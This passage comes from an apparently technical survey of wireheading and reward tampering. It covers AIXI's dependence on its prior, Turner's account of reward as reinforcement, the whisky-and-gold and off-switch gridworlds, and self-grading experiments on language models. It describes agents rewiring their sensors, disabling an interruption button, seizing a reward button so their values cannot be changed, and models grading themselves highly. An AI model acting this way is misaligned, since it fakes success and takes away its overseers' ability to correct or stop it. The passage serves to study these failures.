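
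The penalty applies to actions the agent has already taken. Whether the agent avoids similar actions in future depends on how well its model generalises from those it has taken. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will avoid them, and suggests that researchers may have to estimate the probability instead.

### What would settle the dispute

The two presses show that if no possible percept distinguishes widgets from shells, no agent can be sure of making widgets, however its designers define its goal. This settles only part of the dispute, because the sceptics also claim that agents would accept fakes they could detect.

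A theorem could refute them by showing that a universal agent makes nearly as many real widgets as an agent that knew the true environment from the start, at least wherever some safe experiment can distinguish widgets from fakes. The theorem would have to cover an agent that acts many times, can reach its own sensor and has no list of trustworthy states. None of the existing proposals comes close. Mennen's agent has a universal prior, but somebody has to supply a utility function for every program. Everitt and Hutter's agent learns its utility function but acts only once. De Blanc's method doesn't guarantee that the translated goal is the right one.

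The sceptics could win the argument by finding an environment with something like the scale in it, where every agent that gets its goal from a learned model still ends up with fakes.

An experiment would be less conclusive but easier to carry out. Researchers could give two agents the same learned model and planner, but have one score predicted sensor reports and the other score the model's widget variable. Both agents would be able to rewire the sensor or use the scale. Everyone expects the agent that scores reports to rewire the sensor. The sceptics should expect the other agent to do the same, while Hibbard's argument implies that it will leave the sensor alone and weigh its products. The grid-world simulations with AIXIjs don't answer the question because they included only agents that maximise reward.

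## How much depends on the agent's prior

Suppose rewiring the sensor is worth 9 to the robot if it is safe, and 0 if it triggers something that ends all reward. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to rewiring being safe, rewiring has an expected value of $9p$. Working is worth 6, so the robot rewires only when $p$ is above 2/3. A robot that has never touched its sensor has to get $p$ from its prior and from whatever its history implies about sensors. Ring and Orseau did not specify this probability in their threshold for the delusion box, because they assumed the agent had already explored enough to estimate it.

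A long horizon made up for a lot of bias when a failed rewiring lost the robot only one step of work. It hardly helps when failure is permanent, because a more patient robot has more to lose from rewiring as well as more to gain. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the robot rewires when $p$ is above $0.6/\gamma$, and this threshold falls only from 0.67 to 0.6 as $\gamma$ rises from 0.9 towards 1.

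### The machine behind the prior

AIXI weights each program by its length in bits, which depends on the language the program is written in. The universal Turing machine $U$ in AIXI's formula determines that language, and the formula doesn't specify which machine to use.

Suppose that on one machine the program in which rewiring is safe takes 10 bits and the program in which it is fatal takes 12. Rewiring then has a 0.8 probability of being safe and an expected value of 7.2, so the robot rewires. On a second machine both programs take 12 bits. The probability falls to 0.5 and the expected value to 4.5, so the robot makes widgets. The two robots have the same utility function, history and formula, so what AIXI would do depends on the choice of machine.

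For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine matters little. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a fixed-length translator, so switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to each program. The number of errors a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for it, so a switch adds only a bounded number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI can have no such guarantee, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

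Leike and Hutter's first example is an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions. They build a machine on which every program starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each step. When a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the program reads it. For every program in which rewiring brings more reward, there is an equally long one in which working brings the same percepts. Both actions therefore have equal value, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows.

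### The dogmatic prior

Their second example is more worrying because it applies to agents with unlimited lifetimes. A universal mixture $\xi$ is a weighted average of all the environments in AIXI's class, with every weight positive. $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is the discounted reward that $\xi$ predicts for following policy $\pi$ after history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is as follows.

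For any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that, after every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and has $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon$, $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action under $\xi'$.

The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first departure from $\pi$ it starts to give a reward of 0 and never stops. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. The new mixture is

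$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

(The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1.) While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts give every percept the same probability, so no percept can favour one over the other. The share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the share of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, which gives

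$$V(\text{depart}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon < V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) \le V(\text{follow})$$

Let $\pi$ be the policy of making widgets and never touching the sensor, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. On the scale from 0 to 1, working is worth 0.6 and a safe rewiring is worth 0.9. The punishing environment holds about 91% of the weight. Even if rewiring is perfectly safe in the environments that hold the other 9%, it is worth only about 0.08, so the robot keeps working forever.

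Let $\pi$ now be the policy of rewiring the sensor at once and guarding it afterwards. If the expected value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above 0.1, the same construction produces a robot that wireheads because it expects working to go badly. The construction could even make the robot scrap its processor for the metal. The certain reward of 1 for that widget equals 0.1 on this scale, so any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 works.

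The agent can still deviate from $\pi$ when it expects little value from following it. If the workshop ran out of metal and the robot expected a value below 0.1 from carrying on, the theorem would no longer guarantee that it keeps to its routine.

Leike and Hutter themselves say that a search for natural machines should exclude such priors, but it is hard to say what makes them unnatural. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, an ordinary program needs at most 4 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine, and with $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 it needs at most 10. Translating the other way takes a description of $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and the ordinary machine, and this description is short if the policy is simple. One could require short translators in both directions, but that means choosing a machine to measure from. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by treating the lengths of translators as probabilities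 that one machine simulates another and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

The problem extends beyond AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself. The new proof pairs every environment with a double that punishes departures from $\pi$, and gives the double far more weight than the original.

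The theorem also weakens a natural argument for wireheading, that the most intelligent agent would surely discover it can manipulate its sensor. AIXI is the most intelligent agent according to a measure by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. That measure also depends on the universal machine used to define the prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as possible on a measure that uses a different machine, and a policy of doing nothing can score almost as high as possible if the machine is chosen suitably.

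These existence proofs show that some universal priors produce each outcome, but not how common such priors are. A robot with a sensible prior may therefore still behave as one would expect, but this argument depends heavily on what "sensible" means.

### What evidence can correct

More experience corrects some of the robot's mistakes about its sensor. If it wrongly expects a rewiring to succeed and the failure is harmless, it loses one step and corrects its belief. If the failure is fatal, it has no later steps in which to use what it learned.

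A robot that wrongly expects rewiring to be fatal will avoid wireheading, but it may never correct its mistake. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy, so the robot will learn the value of working very accurately. The result doesn't cover rewiring, because the robot never tries it.

Watching other robots can dispel some fears about rewiring. Suppose the robot believes that every sensor contains a fuse that destroys any robot that touches it. Seeing another robot rewire a sensor and survive would refute that belief. The dogmatic environment $\nu$ has no such rule about other robots. It assigns the same probabilities as $\xi$ to everything the robot might see before it first departs from $\pi$, so seeing other robots successfully rewire sensors a hundred times would leave $\nu$'s 91% share unchanged.

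Forcing the agent to explore would overcome a baseless fear of the sensor that its prior had locked in. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds bouts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, and its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever machine sets the prior. But the optimum here is the best the agent can still do from its current situation, so a robot that has wrecked its processor may satisfy the condition perfectly because it has no better option left. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Forced exploration would therefore also override the agent's well-founded fear of scrapping its processor.

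Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict the prior. Leike and Hutter mention one class of environments in which a Bayesian agent does end up acting optimally, where it can see the full state of the world, it can recover from any mistake, and its effective horizon grows without limit. A robot with a prior limited to that class would have no dogmas about its sensor, but it would also be certain that nothing it did to its processor could be permanent.

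Designers might even want to give an agent a dogmatic prior. One participant in the debate about the anvil problem considered making AIXI believe that smashing its hardware would send it to hell, but worried that this false belief would distort the rest of its picture of the world. The dogmatic prior limits this distortion, because its predictions stay ordinary until the agent departs from $\pi$. But the designers have to write $\pi$ first, and if they can already write a program that makes widgets and leaves the sensor alone, they have little need for AIXI.

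### Priors with no room for the agent

A dogmatic prior still gives the alternatives a small weight, but a hypothesis that the prior excludes has zero weight. No evidence can raise that weight, because learning updates weights by multiplying them.

AIXI's prior leaves out hypotheses in which the agent is a physical object, since all its programs take the agent's actions as given. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives the example of a mushroom that makes a person think differently. AIXI could predict how the mushroom would taste and what it would see after eating it, but not that the mushroom would change AIXI's own choices.

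Bensinger traced this to a single fixed rule connecting the world with experience, under which the agent perceives a number whenever the environment's program prints it. He wanted agents to learn the connection instead. Each bridge hypothesis would pair a description of a physical world with a rule for identifying which events in that world are the agent's percepts and reasoning. The agent would start with a prior favouring simple worlds and simple bridges, then update on evidence.

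Suppose the robot had such a prior. Under the first bridge, its choices come from the processor. Under the second, they arrive at the arm from nowhere, much as AIXI assumes. The second bridge is 10 bits shorter. An engineer holds a magnet near the processor, and the arm moves differently from how the robot chose. This had a probability of 0.8 under the first bridge and 0.1 under the second, so the first gains a factor of 8, or three bits. After four such trials, the first bridge is four times as likely as the second, so its probability between the two is 0.8. This is far above the 0.074 at which the impatient robot stops wanting to scrap its processor.

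The example makes the idea look slightly stronger than it is. The trials would also fit a third hypothesis, that choices come from nowhere but magnets near that box disturb the arm. It differs from the first hypothesis only in what it predicts when the processor is gone, so which of the two the agent favors would again depend on their lengths.

Bensinger presented bridge hypotheses as an open problem and offered no formal prior. One reader thought updateless decision theory already solved the problem. In that theory, an agent considers what would happen, in all the worlds it cares about, if its algorithm gave a certain output for a certain input. Any physical system that implements the algorithm would then give that output, so the agent would need no special rule to link it to its body. Another participant replied that this might be part of a solution, but that the version he knew how to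 write down still chose among maps from sensory inputs to actions.

Others doubted that AIXI's prior excludes as much as Bensinger claimed. The prior contains programs in which the agent's outputs eventually stop mattering and a successor elsewhere in the world controls the arm instead. AIXI could use such a program to consider what a rewritten version of itself would do. One commenter pointed out that the successor has to be computable, so it can't be AIXI. He also noted that these programs would need a high weight before the first self-modification, when the agent has seen nothing to favour them. The computability limit matters less for a physical robot, whose successors are all computable anyway, but the second problem applies to any agent facing an irreversible choice for the first time.

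### A prior that trusts the hardware, up to a point

Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote on LessWrong as Squark, proposed a prior that allows for the agent's body without discarding what its designers know about it. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, she calls Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence inherently Cartesian and proposes replacements.

In an early version, the agent is the starting state of a particular computer. The computer's design determines which changes of state are legitimate, such as a memory cell changing when the program writes to it. A universal prior over everything that might happen to the computer would be too broad, because nobody could write a good program for a machine that might do anything. Kosoy therefore multiplied the weight of a possible history by a factor between 0 and 1 for every illegitimate change in it. A factor of 0 rules out illegitimate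 changes entirely, and the result is much like AIXI with limited computing power. If the factor is above 0, no hypothesis about the hardware is ruled out.

If the factor is 1/8, a history in which a magnet flips two memory cells loses six bits of weight, which a few observations could make up. But if a permanently broken processor counts as breaking the rules at every later step, the history loses 60 bits over 20 steps, which is harder to make up. A revised version seems to avoid this problem by requiring the hardware to have obeyed its rules only until the agent comes into existence. After that, the simulated physics can affect the hardware in any way.

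Kosoy pointed out that such an agent could discover ways of rewriting itself that its computer's design didn't provide for. She compared it to a person who learns enough about brains to operate on her own. The prior doesn't determine how the agent would use this ability. Her framework uses a utility function over the computer's whole history, and she mentioned a discounted sum of inputs as one possibility. A robot with that utility function would know its own hardware well but still value a safe rewiring at 9.

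### Universal agents among their own hypotheses

Recent work gives universal agents priors that include the agents themselves, though mostly to study prediction and games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the oracles of reflective AIXI to define a class of strategies that contains the strategies of agents that reason about that class. The paper uses this class to construct a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers a question that the original work on Self-AIXI left open.

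As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, Self-AIXI treats its own policy and its environment as independent, so the weight of a policy-environment pair is the product of their separate weights. The robot's observations can then change only its beliefs about the workshop, and its actions can change only its beliefs about itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the independence assumption. Its prior covers whole universes, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Suppose the robot's program takes 1,000 bits and an identical robot works at the next bench. An independent prior counts the program twice, for 2,000 bits in all, while a prior over universes can describe the second robot as a copy with perhaps 20 extra bits. The paper proves that under such a prior an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information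 about each other. The preference for short programs therefore gives the robot a reason to learn from its neighbour's accident, and the designer doesn't have to add a bridge rule.

Wyeth and Hutter briefly mention another candidate prior. Its hypotheses predict both actions and percepts, like joint AIXI's, but gain or lose weight only according to how well they predict percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that, unlike joint AIXI's prior, this one always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the weight that AIXI's prior gives them. So an agent could apparently have hypotheses about its own behaviour without becoming much worse at learning ordinary environments. Nobody has worked out how such an agent would treat its hardware.

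Even when the agent is part of its own hypotheses, the prior still depends on the reference machine, because program length still sets the weights. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) suggests a less arbitrary choice of machine. It treats the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent, and uses that environment as the reference machine for measuring the complexity of the agent's behaviour. This gives an outside observer a natural measure, but it is less useful to the agent, which would have to know what kind of computer its world is before it could adopt the matching prior.

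### Knowledge before access

An agent with a good prior may still modify its own code too early. In the debate about the Botworld game, one commenter argued that the short program beats AIXItl in the trade because the program's author knew the rules, not because AIXItl is separated from its environment. On this view, an agent without that knowledge would almost certainly ruin its own program, whatever its theory of itself, unless self-modification were too hard to do by accident before the agent had learned what it was doing.

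A rough calculation supports him. If one text in a million is a working program, a robot that blindly overwrites its code has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its first attempt. Suppose instead that its code stays locked until it gives a particular series of 20 commands, choosing between two commands at each step. Random commands would take at least a million steps, on average, to produce that series, giving the robot plenty of time to study the workshop.

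The argument's original proponent agreed that ignorance was part of the problem and described his objection to AIXI as one about priors. Theorems guarantee that AIXItl's model of the world improves with experience, but he argued that this guarantee is lost once the agent rewrites itself, because nobody can be sure that it still has a model. He thought that training might produce a variant that behaved like AIXItl most of the time and rewrote itself only when that was beneficial, but he didn't know how to do it or whether it was possible. Another commenter suggested giving the agent a built-in instinct for self-preservation, or a guardian to stop it from harming itself until it had learned enough.

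Training of this kind teaches the agent about anything it can safely try or watch. A guardian who blocks every attempt by the agent to edit its own code also keeps it from learning what those edits do, so once the guardian leaves, the agent has to rely on its prior for the actions that matter. The guardian could instead let it practise on copies of itself. After ruining a few dozen, the agent would know which edits leave a working program. Whether it applied that knowledge to itself would depend on whether its prior lets one description cover both the agent and its copies.

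## How much depends on learned heuristics

The robot's choice between working for 6 and rewiring for 9 takes two short sums. AIXI has to do such a sum for every plan in every possible environment. Even with two actions and two percepts, 50 steps can unfold in about 10^30 ways, and AIXI has to weigh the predictions of infinitely many programs. Any agent people can build therefore has to rely on heuristics, rules that choose or value actions without working out all the consequences, such as "When there is metal on the bench, press it."

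An agent with learned heuristics might pursue reward as AIXI does, but less skilfully, missing some opportunities. It might instead pursue widgets, or nothing in particular, if it is made of many rules like the one about metal, which doesn't refer to reward. This could happen even if reward shaped every rule.

### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner argued for this possibility in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. It mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, in which a neural network gives each action a probability. The agent acts, a reward arrives, and the training program adjusts the network's weights $\theta$:

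$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

$\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability the network gave action $a$ after history $h$, and the gradient is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. $R$ is the reward that followed, $b$ is a running average of past rewards, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. An action that brought more reward than usual becomes more likely.

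Suppose engineers train the widget robot this way and its average reward is 0.6. After a successful step, $R - b$ is 0.4, and the update strengthens whatever in the network led the arm to press the metal. After a failed step, $R - b$ is −0.6, and the update weakens whatever led to the failed action. The reward enters only as a multiplier in the update, after the robot has acted, so the network can choose actions without representing or predicting the reward.

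In Turner's example, someone presses a button that updates a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are presumably about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those computations. When the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no motive to press it, because no update has strengthened a plan to obtain updates. Turner allows that an agent which already acts on thoughts like "this will be rewarding" could come to value reward itself. But he sees no more reason to expect such thoughts at the start than to expect a robot trained in a blue room to value blue walls.

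He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The widget robot would fit this definition if it preferred false reports of widgets to real widgets that no sensor counts.

Turner argues that selecting agents that collect a lot of reward need not produce reward optimizers, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. While the sensor works, a robot that pursues widgets and one that pursues reports both earn 0.6 per step, so the updates cannot favour either. He compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who want other things.

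Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward, since it maximises reward by definition. He considers this irrelevant in practice, because he knows of no training method whose agents approach AIXI as they improve.

### Whether exploration leads back to reward

Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of state values and repeatedly updates each one from the values of the states that can follow it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a working robot with a rewired sensor, which will get a reward of 1 at every step, is in a state worth 10. The state one step earlier is therefore worth at least 9, and the one before that at least 8.1. The updates continue back through earlier states until the robot heads for its sensor from anywhere in the workshop.

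According to Turner, these guarantees don't apply to real agents because they hold only if the algorithm explores every state and action. An agent that tried everything once would soon kill itself, so a sensible agent won't explore that thoroughly and may never try wireheading.

Whether a robot learns to wirehead depends heavily on how much it explores. Suppose an untrained robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rewiring its sensor at each step, and training halves this chance every 100 steps because it keeps strengthening the robot's tendency to work. Such robots make about 0.14 attempts on average over their whole lives, and about 87% never make one. If the engineers instead hold the chance at 1 in 1,000, more than 99% of the robots will try it within 5,000 steps. An update that credits the attempt with all the rewards that follow will then strengthen rewiring.

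Even then, the robot may not behave like AIXI. After the rewiring, the reward is 1 whatever the robot does, so the average $b$ rises to 1 and $R - b$ falls to 0. The updates stop, and the robot might go on making widgets out of habit. It would learn to guard its sensor only if somebody sometimes repaired the sensor, because otherwise guarding wouldn't affect the reward.

Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. He expects that by then the agent will value something like putting rubbish in bins, and that it will decline to press the button because it predicts that doing so would strengthen button-pressing and lead to less rubbish in bins. The realistic agent keeps its goal for the same reason, but here the goal is one the agent learned.

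That argument requires more than habits, because the robot has to predict how an update would change it and judge the result by its current values. A network that has only learned to press metal can do neither. A large network might learn to plan internally, but Turner's formula for the update doesn't guarantee it. The protection also has a drawback, which Turner quotes Quintin Pope as pointing out: an agent that wants to keep its values may seize the button to stop people from changing them.

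### Whether planning leads back to reward

In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay concerns model-free policy gradients, which don't use a model to predict the consequences of actions. A later post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms his argument doesn't cover. It cites the writer gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

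AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching ahead for winning moves, is a common counterexample. If the widget robot has a learned model that predicts reward and a planner that picks the plan with the most predicted reward, then it uses reward to make decisions. It could study a wiring diagram, work out that rewiring yields a reward of 9, and do it on its first attempt, without having to discover it by accident. This seems a good reply to the argument from limited exploration, but it still matters whether the robot's model predicts reward from widgets or from reports, which is the question behind Cohen and colleagues' argument.

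Another reply, which also applies to model-free agents, is that reward and task rarely agree perfectly during training. Suppose the sensor misses widgets that land on the left side of the tray. A robot that cares only about widgets will then earn less reward than one that pays attention to the sensor's reports, so training will favour the second robot. One critic of Turner's essay argued that limited exploration would teach an agent to value the task over reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice.

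A single mismatch doesn't necessarily produce a reward optimizer, because the update could just strengthen a habit of putting widgets on the right. A robot that has learned dozens of such corrections might do better with one general rule, "do what brings reports". Turner accepts something similar for agents with varied training. If an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, training strengthens the skills for each task only some of the time, while every task could strengthen thoughts about reward. He adds that every task equally strengthens a general motive to do whatever activity is being rewarded.

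Turner also wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models. He has since become less sceptical that such agents could seek reward, because they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Updates can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start of that training.

Human behavior is weak evidence for either side. Turner thinks most people avoid drugs that would hijack their reward circuitry because they have learned to care about other things, such as dogs. A critic replied that much in the human brain is not reinforcement learning, and that these other parts may explain much of what people want.

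### Algorithms that don't keep their goals

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list three conditions for the argument that an agent will preserve its utility function:

1. The agent predicts future scenarios with a model and judges them by its current utility function.
2. It can predict how modifying itself would change its later policy.
3. Its reward function does not itself favour the modification.

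Many standard learning algorithms fail at least one of them. Model-free agents fail the first, because they learn the value of an action from the rewards that follow it. Suppose the robot is model-free and once edits its reward program to always return 1. It will learn from experience that the edit is worth 9. It cannot run the old program on the futures that follow the edit, so it never learns that the old program would have scored them at 0.

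Off-policy agents fail the second condition. These agents learn about one policy, usually the best they know, while following another. Q-learning is the standard example. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Sarsa, an on-policy method, moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

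where $a'$ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, however often something prevents it. It resembles the ignorant agent, which expects its present policy to stay in force after any modification.

Learned reward functions can fail the third condition. If people train the robot's reward program on their ratings and happen to rate a tidy, idle robot highly, the program may reward a modification that makes the robot idle.

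### The whisky and gold test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, included one for the second condition. The agent crosses a grid to reach a gold coin, which gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it takes random actions most of the time and needs much longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk. The designers wanted it to learn to walk around the flask.

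A similar temptation for the widget robot might be a solvent that brings a reward of 1 when the robot drinks it. Afterwards, the robot carries out its chosen action on only 10% of steps and flails uselessly on the rest. Q-learning values a drink at

1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4

because it assumes that the robot will work as well as ever. This is the same sum that led the robot to scrap its processor. Sarsa learns that a drunk robot makes 0.06 widgets per step, which is worth 0.6 in total, and values the drink at

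1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54.

The Sarsa robot therefore avoids drinking. The Q-learning robot may still prefer to drink after being drunk a thousand times, because its estimate is correct for a robot that could follow the best policy.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) rebuilt the test on a smaller grid, four squares by two instead of six by three. Here, whisky replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one 90% of the time, whether or not the agent explores on its own. Random steps do less harm on a small grid, so this version biases them away from the goal.

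The test is now mainly of historical interest. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the gridworlds to four language models without training them on the task. The models' average scores on whisky and gold ranged from about 44 to 48, around the estimated maximum of 45. These results don't solve the problem for Q-learning, because the models weren't learning from the consequences of being drunk. The scores also don't show whether the models foresaw what whisky would do.

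Everitt, Lea and Hutter point out that Q-learning, like the ignorant agent, has no reason to stop its owners from altering its policy. An on-policy agent that learns to avoid whisky may learn to avoid the off-switch for the same reason. In the gridworld collection's off-switch test, the agent's route crosses a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the episode ends, but it can detour to a button that disables the interruption. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the button. Q-learning ignores it if an interruption overrides the agent's actions, but in this test the interruption traps the agent on the square, and pressing the button earns the highest reward.

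### An agent that predicts its own habits

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed a universal agent that relies on its own habits, called Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). AIXI values an action on the assumption that it will choose perfectly from then on. Self-AIXI instead predicts what it will do, using a weighted mixture of policies that it updates on its own past actions, in the same way that it updates its mixture of environments on percepts. It then picks the action with the highest value of

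$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\; Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the mixture of policies and $\xi$ is the mixture of environments. $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent is following policy $\pi$, and $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the probability that it is in environment $\nu$. $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards.

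Self-AIXI searches only over its next action. It chooses an action at least as good as the behaviour it predicted for itself, then uses the record of that action to make its next prediction. Small improvements therefore become part of the behaviour it predicts, and it searches for further improvements from there. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

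The main theorem is that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI approaches zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces. Suppose both agents have learned that rewiring the sensor is worth 9 and making widgets is worth 6. If a Self-AIXI robot made widgets forever, its value would stay 3 below AIXI's. The theorem rules this out, so the robot's habits could delay wireheading but not prevent it.

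In this case they would not even delay it, because a single action completes the rewiring. But suppose rewiring takes two steps. AIXI values it at 0 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 and starts at once. Self-AIXI has to predict whether it will finish. If it gives a probability $q$ to finishing and otherwise expects to go back to work, starting is worth

8.1*q* + 5.4(1 − *q*) = 5.4 + 2.7*q*

which exceeds 6 only when *q* is above 0.22. A robot with a long record of steady work might put *q* at 0.05 and never start. It would be wrong about itself, because halfway through, finishing would be worth 9 and it would finish. But its record contains no half-finished rewiring that could correct the mistake.

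To exclude such traps, the theorem has to assume that the agent is what Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, an unusual action must not multiply the agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value by $1/\gamma$ or more, which is about 1.11 for the robot. By the robot's predictions about itself, the shortfall is 2.1 while it works and 2.85 when it is halfway through rewiring, an increase by a factor of about 1.36, which exceeds that limit. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds for Self-AIXI apart from some exotic cases. The two-step rewiring doesn't look very exotic, although a prior that gave more weight to the robot finishing what it starts would avoid the trap.

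The theorem also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers, and Catt and colleagues leave open which interesting classes of policies meet this requirement. They deliberately chose a weak standard of success. Stricter standards require an agent to eventually act optimally in every environment. AIXI fails these standards, and Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents that meet them are certain to die. This supports Turner's point that thorough exploration is dangerous.

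The convergence result implies that an agent can rely heavily on habits and still end up as a reward maximiser, provided it keeps checking its next action against expected reward. Turner's network has no such check. Its actions come directly from the habits that past updates strengthened, so the result doesn't apply to it.

### A program scored from outside

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove the separate step in which an agent chooses an action. Designers write a program of at most $l$ bits and place it in the world. From then on, the world runs the program, and may change or destroy it, as it does with everything else. The best program is

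$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \,:\, \ell(\pi_1) \le l} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_1 \dots \pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1 \dots \pi_{t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_1 \dots \pi_t) + V(\pi_1 \dots \pi_t)\big]$$

The designers write the program $\pi_1$, and $\pi_t$ is whatever occupies its place at step $t$. $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state under the designers' best estimate of how the world works, $u$ is a utility function, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The limit of $l$ bits applies only at the start, so the program can grow later if the world has room for it.

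AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future action, but Orseau and Ring's has only one, over the initial program. Everything after that is a prediction of what the world will do, so they write that only processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, make genuine choices. The formula also avoids the problem of an agent having to simulate itself, because it scores each program by what happens when the world runs it. The highest-scoring program may or may not reason about itself.

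One of their examples uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The program starts as a square of cells, and $u$ is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a program may need to learn about its surroundings to score well. But $u$ could just as well count all the cells in the grid that are on, most of which have never been part of the program.

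In both cases $u$ is the designers' utility function, which, as Orseau and Ring note, need not appear anywhere in the winning program. Suppose $u$ counts widgets and the program can be at most 1,000 bits long. A short script that repeats the motions of widget-making scores 6. A planner that pursues sensor reports rewires the sensor, stands idle and scores 0. A planner that pursues widgets might score 7 by maintaining its tools, but at 5,000 bits it is too long. The script wins, though it has no goal in any ordinary sense. If $u$ instead counted sensor reports, the script "rewire the sensor, then stop" would score 9 and win without representing reward.

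Whether an embedded agent has goals about external objects therefore depends partly on what we count as the agent. Orseau and Ring ask whether the initial program, the utility function or the horizon defines its identity. If the utility function is part of the agent, the script has a goal about widgets by definition. If the agent is only the program, we have to examine the program to find out whether it has such a goal.

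Like reward in Turner's account, the formula selects a program by its effects and does not determine its motives, if it has any. A program that valued shiny objects could be selected if widgets were the shiniest things it could make. Nobody can search all programs of a useful length, and Orseau and Ring admit that people know far too little about $\rho$. In practice, designers have to find programs by training them, and training tests each program in only a few of the situations it may later encounter.

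### Evidence from trained language models

The experiment closest to wireheading let language models set their own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) first proved that if an agent can always take an action that earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step, then that action is better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, whatever the discount factor. Impatience could keep the widget robot working because it had to give up a step of work to rewire itself, whereas a model gives up nothing by writing down a high grade.

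Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They used the policy-gradient update above for 500 rounds under three conditions:

| Condition | Model grades its own answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

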